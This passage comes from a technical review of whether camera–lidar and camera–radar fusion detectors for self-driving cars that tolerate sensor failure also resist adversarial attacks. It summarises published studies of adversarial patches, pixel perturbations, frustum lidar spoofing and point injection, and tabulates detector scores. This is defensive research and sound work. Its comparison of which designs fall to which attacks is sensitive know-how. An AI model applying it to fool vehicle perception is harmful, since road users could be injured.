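| Masking the lidar echoes from one object | A normal scan with a gap | An object that returns no points | Only if the detector copes with such gaps |
| Shaking a camera's components with sound | A distorted image | Motion blur | Partly |
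| Firing laser pulses that imitate a car's echoes | A plausible car that isn't there | None | No |
| Sticking a printed pattern on an object | A sharp image that the network misreads | None | No |
| Placing an object designed to go undetected by both sensors | Misleading data from both | None | No |

Researchers have demonstrated attacks near both ends of this table on real equipment. *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023) describes how one team blinded the cameras of a Tesla Model S and another deceived the lidar software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, in 75% of attempts.

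*SoK* (2026), a separate survey with the same abbreviation in its title, distinguishes attacks that hide objects from attacks that create fake ones. Mud, lost beams and missing images mostly hide objects, so failure benchmarks provide little evidence about how well a detector resists convincing fakes.

Even where tolerance of a failure should carry over to attack, the average score may not, because an attacker can choose the conditions. Suppose a detector without lidar finds 90% of pedestrians by day and 40% at night, and a tenth of the test scenes are at night. Its average is 85%, but an attacker who waits until night faces a detector that finds only 40%. The attack can also be cruder than the failure it resembles and still work, since it only needs to last while the pedestrian is in the road.

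Training a detector with the whole lidar missing prepares it poorly for an attack that deletes one car's lidar points. The rest of the scan still works, so the detector can treat the empty patch as evidence that the road is clear, as CMT probably did with a narrow lidar view.

When false data is plausible, fusion's protection depends on whether the two sensors still agree. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) finds that fusion gives some protection against simple lidar spoofing, because the fake points have no matching object in the image. It then introduces the frustum attack, which keeps the fake points consistent with the image. A frustum is the wedge of space that projects onto one region of the image. If a real car is 20 metres ahead, fake points 30 metres away along the same line of sight also land on the car in the image.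 The camera does not measure distance directly, so it does little to expose them.

### Why the two might go together

A detector that relies less on one sensor gives an attacker less to gain from corrupting that sensor. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analyse this with a linear model. The quantity to predict is

$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$$

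where only the camera measures $z_1$ (say, colour), only the lidar measures $z_2$ (depth), and both measure $z_3$ (whether an object is there). The model can take $z_3$ from the camera with weight $g_1$ and from the lidar with weight $g_2$, provided that $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$. Every such split is perfect on clean data, so accuracy on clean data gives training no reason to prefer a balanced one.

The splits differ once a sensor is noisy. If noise of variance $\sigma^2$ affects each of the camera's measurements, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(\beta_1^2 + g_1^2)$, and for the lidar it is $\sigma^2(\beta_2^2 + g_2^2)$. With $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 2$ and $\beta_3 = 2$, the errors in units of $\sigma^2$ are:

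| Source of the shared information | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Error, noisy camera | Error, noisy lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Mostly the camera | 1.75 | 0.25 | 4.06 | 4.06 |

Training with noise on both sensors at once leads to the equal split. Kim and Ghosh get the last row by minimising the larger of the two single-sensor errors instead. Their training method for real detectors is based on the same idea. It corrupts one sensor at a time and trains the detector on whichever corruption does more harm.

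In this model, the same split also protects best against an attack on one sensor. An attacker who can change the lidar's measurements by a total size of $b$ (the square root of the summed squares) can shift the prediction by at most $b\sqrt{\beta_2^2+g_2^2}$. This limit is $2.8b$ when the shared information comes only from the lidar and $2.0b$ in the last row. However, the argument assumes that the size of the change is limited, and a fake car made of lidar points is not a small change.

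A security analysis by Zhang, Luo and colleagues provides some support for a link between tolerating sensor failure and resisting attack. In their analysis, many attacks affect the vehicle's driving only if the attacked sensor dominates the fusion. Modality dropout reduces that dominance in one respect, since a detector trained with it no longer fails completely when the lidar points disappear.

### Why training for failure might not help

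A detector that can find objects with one sensor alone may also accept false objects from that sensor. In the toy example, the camera's 1.0 is too little to find the car without lidar. Suppose training raises it to 2.0, so that the detector can still find the car if either sensor is lost. Suppose also that the image shows a car but the lidar scan is empty at that spot. An attacker may have removed the lidar points of a real car or put a fake car into the image.

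If the empty patch counts as −0.3, the total is 1.7 and the detector reports both the real car and the fake one. If it counts as −0.7, the total is 1.3 and the detector reports neither. No setting gets both cases right. Training on objects that return no lidar points favours the first setting. This helps the detector find a wet black car, or an object whose lidar points have been removed, but also makes it easier to fool with a false image.

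Real data contain more clues than these two numbers. A real car blocks the laser, so echoes from the road behind where the camera shows one suggest that the image is false. A detector could also check whether the car was there a moment ago. But training on missing sensors does not teach a network to use such clues, because with one sensor absent, there is nothing to compare.

Routers protect a detector when a sensor fails, but they also let an attacker target the choice of sensor as well as the detection. Very dark images already mislead MoME's router without any attack, and an attacker could search for images that do the same. An attacker could also combine two attacks. Masking the lidar echoes around one object might make the router choose the camera decoder, and a printed pattern would then only have to fool the camera. This would be harder to carry out than a single attack.

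### What image classification found

Image classifiers provide much more evidence on whether the two kinds of robustness go together. Most of these experiments use attacks that change every pixel slightly, which an attacker at the roadside can't do, and a classifier has no second sensor to fall back on. The results therefore suggest what training can achieve but don't predict how fusion detectors will perform.

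In 2019, two papers reached apparently opposite conclusions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that errors under random noise and errors under attack have the same origin. If a flat boundary separates correct from incorrect answers, and random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value causes errors with probability $\mu$, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

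$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values and $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original. An error rate of 1% then implies an error only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. Ford and colleagues found that real networks roughly follow this rule.

The formula links the two kinds of robustness, but a low average error rate under noise guarantees little about the distance to the nearest error. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles that distance, from 0.23 to 0.48.

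Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two are independent. They trained one network on ten ordinary disturbances, including noise, blur and rotation. They trained others on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. The scores are fractions of clean accuracy, and the attacker in the last column knows the network's weights:

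| Training | Ten disturbances, mean | Noise | Low contrast | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| On the ten disturbances | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| On attacked images | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. In the table, adversarial training leaves the mean unchanged because it helps with noise and hurts with low contrast. Ford and colleagues saw the same pattern, with adversarial training reducing accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from about 85% to 55%. But they found that training on noise moderately improved resistance to attack, whereas Laugros and colleagues found almost no benefit from their broader mix.

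Later results mostly fit this uneven pattern. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models. One network trained on random noise kept 99.12% of its correct answers under small random noise, but classified 0.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A version trained on attacked images kept 99.63% of its correct answers under random noise and classified 46.34% of images correctly under AutoAttack, although its accuracy on clean images was about 10 points lower. Training on attacked images therefore also improved tolerance of random noise, but training on random noise did not help against attacks.

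That benefit doesn't extend to all corruptions. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 models and found a trade-off between resistance to attack and resistance to corruption within each architecture. Adversarial training lowered the score of ResNet50, a common image network, from 23.3 to 15.3 on a benchmark of 15 noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, in which adversarial training improved resistance to attack by about 25% and reduced resistance to corruption by about 23%.

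Object detection is closer to the task of a fusion detector. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 object detectors on ordinary images and found no correlation between their scores under attack and under corruption. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmark used each detector's worst score across all the corruptions, and those scores were so low that a correlation would be hard to detect.

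## What do experiments on both failure and attack show?

Few studies test the same detectors under both sensor failure and attack. Those that do show that a fusion detector can lose little accuracy when its cameras go black, yet lose most of its accuracy when an attacker alters the images. The most detailed comparison includes only two fusion detectors, and none of the studies includes detectors trained to work with a sensor missing.

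### Seven detectors, corrupted and attacked

Zhu and colleagues tested five camera-only detectors and two fusion detectors on the nuScenes validation set to find out whether placing image features on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid makes a detector more robust. Among the camera-only detectors, BEVDet, BEVDepth and BEVFormer use such a grid, while FCOS3D and DETR3D do not. Of the fusion detectors, the MIT version of BEVFusion places its image features on a grid and TransFusion does not.

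For the failure tests, the team applied 12 kinds of noise, blur and digital distortion to the images, at the third of five severities, and left the lidar data alone. For the attacks, they assumed that the attacker knows the network's weights. One attack changes the pixels in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the detector's error, but never moves a pixel by more than a set number of its 255 brightness levels. Another covers part of every object with a square patch and optimises the patch's colours separately for each frame. The mAP scores were:

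| Detector | Sensors | Image features on a grid | Clean | Mean of 12 corruptions | Pixel changes of at most 1 level | Patches at 10% of object size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Camera | No | 29.8 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| BEVDet | Camera | Yes | 29.2 | 13.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| BEVDepth | Camera | Yes | 33.2 | 17.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| DETR3D | Camera | No | 34.7 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| BEVFormer | Camera | Yes | 37.0 | 23.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
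| TransFusion | Both | No | 67.2 | 66.4 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| BEVFusion (Liu) | Both | Yes | 68.5 | 65.6 | 30.7 | 29.1 |

Among the camera-only detectors, the grid-based designs BEVDet and BEVDepth scored well above FCOS3D on corrupted images but well below it under attack. Because they use smaller images than FCOS3D, they were retrained at twice the resolution. This made them more resistant to attack, but FCOS3D was still more resistant.

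The other pair supports the pattern only weakly. BEVFormer leads DETR3D by about as much on corrupted images as on clean ones. Under attack, the two score almost the same in the table, though DETR3D leads more clearly (19.5 to 15.7) when the attacker may change each pixel by only a tenth of a level. Results on real night scenes are mixed. BEVDepth (13.2) and BEVDet (12.0) scored slightly below FCOS3D (13.9), but BEVFormer still led DETR3D by 20.1 to 16.0.

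Zhu and colleagues suggest that the grid gives an attacker more to corrupt because it represents all the surrounding space, even the empty parts. BEVFormer and DETR3D use the same type of image network, and the attack changed its features by almost the same amount in both, so BEVFormer's extra weakness should arise after that network. When the team plotted BEVFormer's grid under attack, places without objects lit up, and the detector reported many false boxes.

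Of the two fusion detectors, BEVFusion did worse under both corruption and attack. It scored lower than TransFusion under eight of the 12 corruptions and lost more of its clean score under all 12. The average gap was only 0.8 points under corruption, but 17 to 18 points under attack. BEVFusion's greater reliance on images could explain both gaps, though it is an advantage when the images are good. In night scenes, BEVFusion scored 43.9 and TransFusion 39.8.

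The size of the disturbance explains little of the difference between failure and attack. BEVFusion scored 63.4 in these tests under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 46 brightness levels, but an attack that changed each pixel by at most one level cut the score to 30.7. The attack does more damage because it pushes all the network's features in the most harmful direction, whereas random noise pushes them in many directions and the effects mostly cancel out.

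The team also blanked three of the six cameras, no two of them adjacent, and scored only objects in the overlap between two cameras' views, which one working camera could still see. The fusion detectors lost little. BEVFormer had an NDS of 37.0 and DETR3D 32.0, and these fell to 35.5 and 30.6 when the other three cameras were blanked instead. Zhu and colleagues credit the grid for BEVFormer's lead, but BEVFormer also led on these objects when all cameras worked, by 45.0 to 39.1. Each detector kept about 82% of its all-camera score in the first test and 78 to 79% in the second, so the grid doesn't seem to have made BEVFormer more tolerant of missing cameras.

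### A false image can cost more than no image

BEVFusion's score of 29.1 under patches is far below the 58.8 that Park and colleagues measured with all six images black. Both teams tested the MIT version and report a clean mAP of 68.5 and a clean NDS of 71.4, so they very probably used the same model. Other published scores for the MIT version without cameras range from about 56 to 63.

| Camera input, with the lidar working normally | BEVFusion (Liu), mAP | TransFusion, mAP |
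|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| None (lidar-only network) | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| One patch design per object class, 10% size | 61.4 | 65.0 |
| All six images black | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| Patches fixed to each object for a whole scene, 10% size | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| Patches optimised for each frame, 10% size | 29.1 | 46.5 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7.5 | 28.3 |

BEVFusion loses about 10 points when its camera images are black, 39 when frame-by-frame patches are added, even though most of each image stays intact, and 61 when every pixel is changed slightly. If a vehicle detected the attack, it could do much better by ignoring its cameras. As in the toy example, a false image can cancel good lidar evidence.

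The exact gaps mean little because the protocols differ. Each team ran its own code, and Park and colleagues report a slightly lower clean score for TransFusion, 66.9. Zhu and colleagues also used the annotations to place a patch on every object, which an attacker at the roadside could not do. But the lidar data were undamaged in every row, and the differences are far larger than the usual spread between papers.

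A patch does more harm when the attacker can tailor it more closely to a particular object and moment. When one design had to work for every object of a class, such as all the cars in the dataset, BEVFusion scored 61.4, slightly better than with black images. TransFusion scored 65.0, about the same as its lidar-only version. The patches fixed to objects for a whole scene are perhaps the most informative case. Like a printed sheet, they keep the same colours from frame to frame and change shape with the viewing angle. Both detectors scored lower with these patches than with black images.

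The pixel attack is less realistic, because the attacker would need access to the image data inside the vehicle. At its weakest setting, it changes pixels by a tenth of a brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. That setting still lowered BEVFusion's score to 62.8, below that of the lidar-only network.

Missed objects and false boxes both lower mAP. The attacks aimed to increase the detector's overall error, so a lower mAP could reflect either or both. A vehicle might therefore fail to brake for a real car or brake when there is none.

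### Patches on the road and on objects

In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six fusion detectors through the camera alone. They first searched for the parts of the image where changes harmed detection most. These parts were mostly the objects for TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting, but covered the whole scene, including the road, for both detectors named BEVFusion.

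The team then tried two kinds of patch. One lies on the road near a vehicle that is standing still, for example at a junction, and aims to hide everything around it. The other sits on a single object and aims to hide only that object. For four of the detectors, Park and colleagues provide a matching failure score:

| Detector | All images black, share of mAP kept | Patch on the road, share of mAP kept | Patch on one object, share of its confidence kept |
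|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 92% | 100% | 11% |
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 86% | 62% | 31% |
| BEVFusion (Liang) | 83% | 43% | 24% |
| DeepInteraction | 77% | 100% | 17% |

A detector's failure score does not predict how well it withstands either attack. Black images hurt DeepInteraction the most, yet the patch on the road had no effect on it. With the patch on the road, the two BEVFusions fell from 88.6 to 55.3 mAP (Liu) and from 82.4 to 35.3 (Liang). TransFusion handles black images best, but a patch on an object cut its average confidence in that object from 0.655 to 0.070, the largest drop of the six detectors. Only ratios are comparable here, because Cheng and colleagues used 375 selected frames on which the detectors score far higher than on the full validation set.

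TransFusion's design probably explains its results. Each object query uses image features only from around its own box, so a patch on the road usually falls outside that area, while a patch on the object falls in the middle of it. In BEVFusion, convolutions pass image features from square to square. The version by Liang and colleagues also scales each feature channel by a weight computed from the whole map, so a strong pattern anywhere in the scene can affect every square. This could be why it lost the most, though nobody has tested that explanation.

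Cheng and colleagues patched one object and left the rest clean, whereas Zhu and colleagues patched every object at once. This difference may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, patches on objects degraded BEVFusion much more than TransFusion. If patches affect BEVFusion across the whole scene, the detection of each car was degraded by its neighbours' patches as well as its own. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the mAP for the unpatched objects hardly changed in any detector.

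The two teams also measured different things. mAP depends on how boxes rank against one another, so a car with a confidence of 0.07 still counts as found if few false boxes rank above it. A vehicle that ignores boxes with confidence below 0.3 would miss that car. TransFusion could therefore keep a fairly high mAP while its confidence in the patched objects fell sharply.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a printed patch. They photographed volunteers standing in the same positions as three pedestrians in a nuScenes scene, then replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames with these photographs. The patch lowered the average detection confidence for the pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. The lidar points still came from the original recording, so the test did not include the echoes that the lidar would have received from the patch.

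### When the attack includes the lidar

With no lidar points, TransFusion and BEVFusion both score about zero, but they respond differently to attacks. Zhu and colleagues combined image and lidar changes of several strengths, and found that BEVFusion was less robust than TransFusion when they altered only the images but more robust when they altered only the points. This fits the trade-off in Kim and Ghosh's linear model. When both sensors were attacked, BEVFusion tended to be more vulnerable.

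In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2024) hid a car from a fusion detector by adding a limited number of lidar points above it, without changing the image. Failure tests that delete lidar points would not reveal this weakness, because the attack leaves the car's own points in place.

Attacking both sensors can reduce a fusion detector's scores to zero. In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to attack DAL, another fusion detector. With patches in the images alone, DAL scored 20 mAP for cars and 13 for pedestrians. Adding specially shaped objects that disturb the lidar cut both scores to 0. The results don't include DAL's scores without an attack, so we can't tell how much the image patches alone lowered them. According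 to the abstract, the attack also transfers to BEVFusion, but the transfer experiment used BEVFormer, which has no lidar input.

Tests of lidar attacks must also account for the older scans that nuScenes detectors merge with the latest one. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) inserted an artificial traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and optimised its colours and shape to hide it from BEVFusion, DeepInteraction and BEVFormer. For the fusion detectors, they computed the cone's echoes separately for the current scan and for each of the nine or ten earlier ones. How they built the earlier scans affected both how easily a detector found the unaltered cone and how well the attack seemed to work. An attack test that altered only the latest scan would leave most of the lidar evidence in place, as may have happened in some object-failure tests.

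*Unity is Strength?* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for testing whether fusion protects against physical sensor attacks. It covers five kinds of lidar attack and six kinds of camera attack, and compares seven fusion detectors with five that use a single sensor. It models the attacks as corruptions of the data, much as failure benchmarks model faults. This makes the benchmark easy to run on many detectors, but a fixed corruption shows the typical effect of an attack, not the worst that an attacker could do to a particular network.

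*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022; first appeared in 2020) found that, among detectors that draw 2D boxes, fusion networks were usually more accurate and more robust to an attack on one sensor than single-sensor networks. The later results for 3D detectors agree. Under every image attack that Zhu and colleagues tested, both fusion detectors scored far above the camera-only ones.

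The older study also trained detectors on attacked data. Early fusion resisted attack better than late fusion without this training, but the two did about equally well with it. Training on attacks against only one sensor often made the detector less robust, so training with one damaged sensor does not necessarily help. These results may not apply to today's detectors.

### A check with cameras and radar

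Camera–lidar detectors usually rely more on lidar, whereas camera–radar detectors usually rely more on the camera, because radar returns only a few points per object. If a detector's reliance on a sensor determines how much harm corrupting that sensor does, the camera should be the weaker point in camera–radar detectors.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested two detectors, CRN and RADIANT, along with three networks that estimate depth. They applied eight distortions to the front camera's images and three to the radar data. At the strongest settings, the detectors' mAP scores changed as follows:

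| Distortion | CRN | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 47.3 → 35.3 | 36.3 → 27.2 |
| Vertical motion blur | 47.3 → 35.4 | 36.3 → 27.2 |
| An extra lens in front of the camera | 47.3 → 36.6 | 36.3 → 27.0 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 57.5 → 55.9 | 38.0 → 37.0 |
| 50% fake radar points added | 57.5 → 53.7 | 38.0 → 37.2 |
| Radar depths wrong by 200% | 57.5 → 53.0 | 38.0 → 36.5 |

The clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests (by 10 points for CRN), so only the relative losses are comparable. The camera distortions lowered both detectors' scores by about a quarter, while the radar changes lowered them by at most 8%. The camera is therefore the weaker point here, as expected. The camera distortions also degraded the depth networks more than the radar distortions did.

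These distortions behave more like failures than attacks, although Zhou and colleagues call them attacks. None of them exploits knowledge of the network, and several resemble a dirty lens or a vibrating camera. At the strongest settings, seven of the eight distortions left RADIANT with scores between 27.0 and 27.2, as one would expect if the front camera had stopped contributing. The optimised attacks on BEVFusion, by contrast, drove its score far below that of its lidar-only version.

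The study therefore supports the link between reliance and damage, but it can't show whether a camera–radar detector that tolerates blur also resists an optimised attack.

### How much can seven detectors show?

The results of Zhu and colleagues allow a rough calculation of whether tolerance of failure and of attack go together. Each detector gets one rank for the share of its clean mAP that it keeps under the 12 corruptions, and another for the share that it keeps under an attack. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

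| Attack | Five camera-only detectors | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes of at most 1 level | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Patches optimised for each frame, 10% size | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| One patch design per class, 2% size | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The detectors' rankings under failure and under attack range from complete disagreement to close agreement, depending on the attack and on which detectors are included. The correlation is always higher with all seven included, because the two fusion detectors come first and second in every ranking. Both still had undamaged lidar data in these tests, so their lead shows that a second sensor helps when someone corrupts the first. It doesn't show whether the more failure-tolerant of two fusion detectors also resists attack better.

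Even the correlation of 0.6 across all seven detectors is very uncertain, because with so few detectors the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. The complete reversal among the five would occur by chance in only one of 120 random orders if the detectors were independent. But they fall into two families, with FCOS3D, BEVDet and BEVDepth using one general kind of network and DETR3D and BEVFormer using another. Related detectors tend to share weaknesses, so these count as fewer than five independent cases. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 independent detectors.

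The study compares only two fusion detectors, TransFusion and BEVFusion. TransFusion did better under both image corruption and image attack, but with only two detectors, the two rankings would agree half the time by chance.

A few detectors are enough to show that tolerating camera failure does not guarantee resistance to camera attack. BEVFusion kept 86% of its mAP with black images but only 42% with patches. TransFusion kept 92% with black images, yet a single patch removed almost all its confidence in an object. These cases do not show whether more failure-tolerant detectors tend to resist attack better on average.

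### The detectors built for sensor loss

No published study appears to have attacked CMT, UniBEV, MetaBEV or MoME. Wang and colleagues, who built UniBEV, and Park and colleagues, who built MoME, did not include an attacker in their tests. The question matters most for these four detectors because their designers trained them to work when a sensor is missing. BEVFusion, TransFusion and DeepInteraction, which feature in most of the attack studies, had no such training in their standard versions.

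Recent work has not filled the gap. In November 2026, Cui and colleagues used BEVFusion and DeepInteraction as their fusion detectors. *Agent-OBJ* (2026), from the same month, describes an attack on a detector called MambaFusion, using artificial pedestrian-like objects in 50 frames from ten scenes. At least two detectors have that name and only one of them was trained with modality dropout, so the name alone doesn't show whether the attack tested dropout training. The newer *SoK* survey finds that attacks on the fusion process itself remain relatively little explored. It proposes one that would combine an infrared laser aimed at the camera with fake lidar points to make the detector report a pedestrian that isn't there.

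Failure tests give some idea of what an attack might do. In the tests of the Post Fusion Stabilizer, MoME scored about 19 points lower with very dark, noisy images than with black ones. A bad image can therefore lower its score more than a missing one, even when nobody has optimised the image to cause errors.

CMT scores lower with lidar data that is half a second late and uncorrected than with no lidar at all. An attacker who could forge the lidar's timestamps, as in DejaVu, might therefore do more harm by delaying its data than by switching the lidar off.
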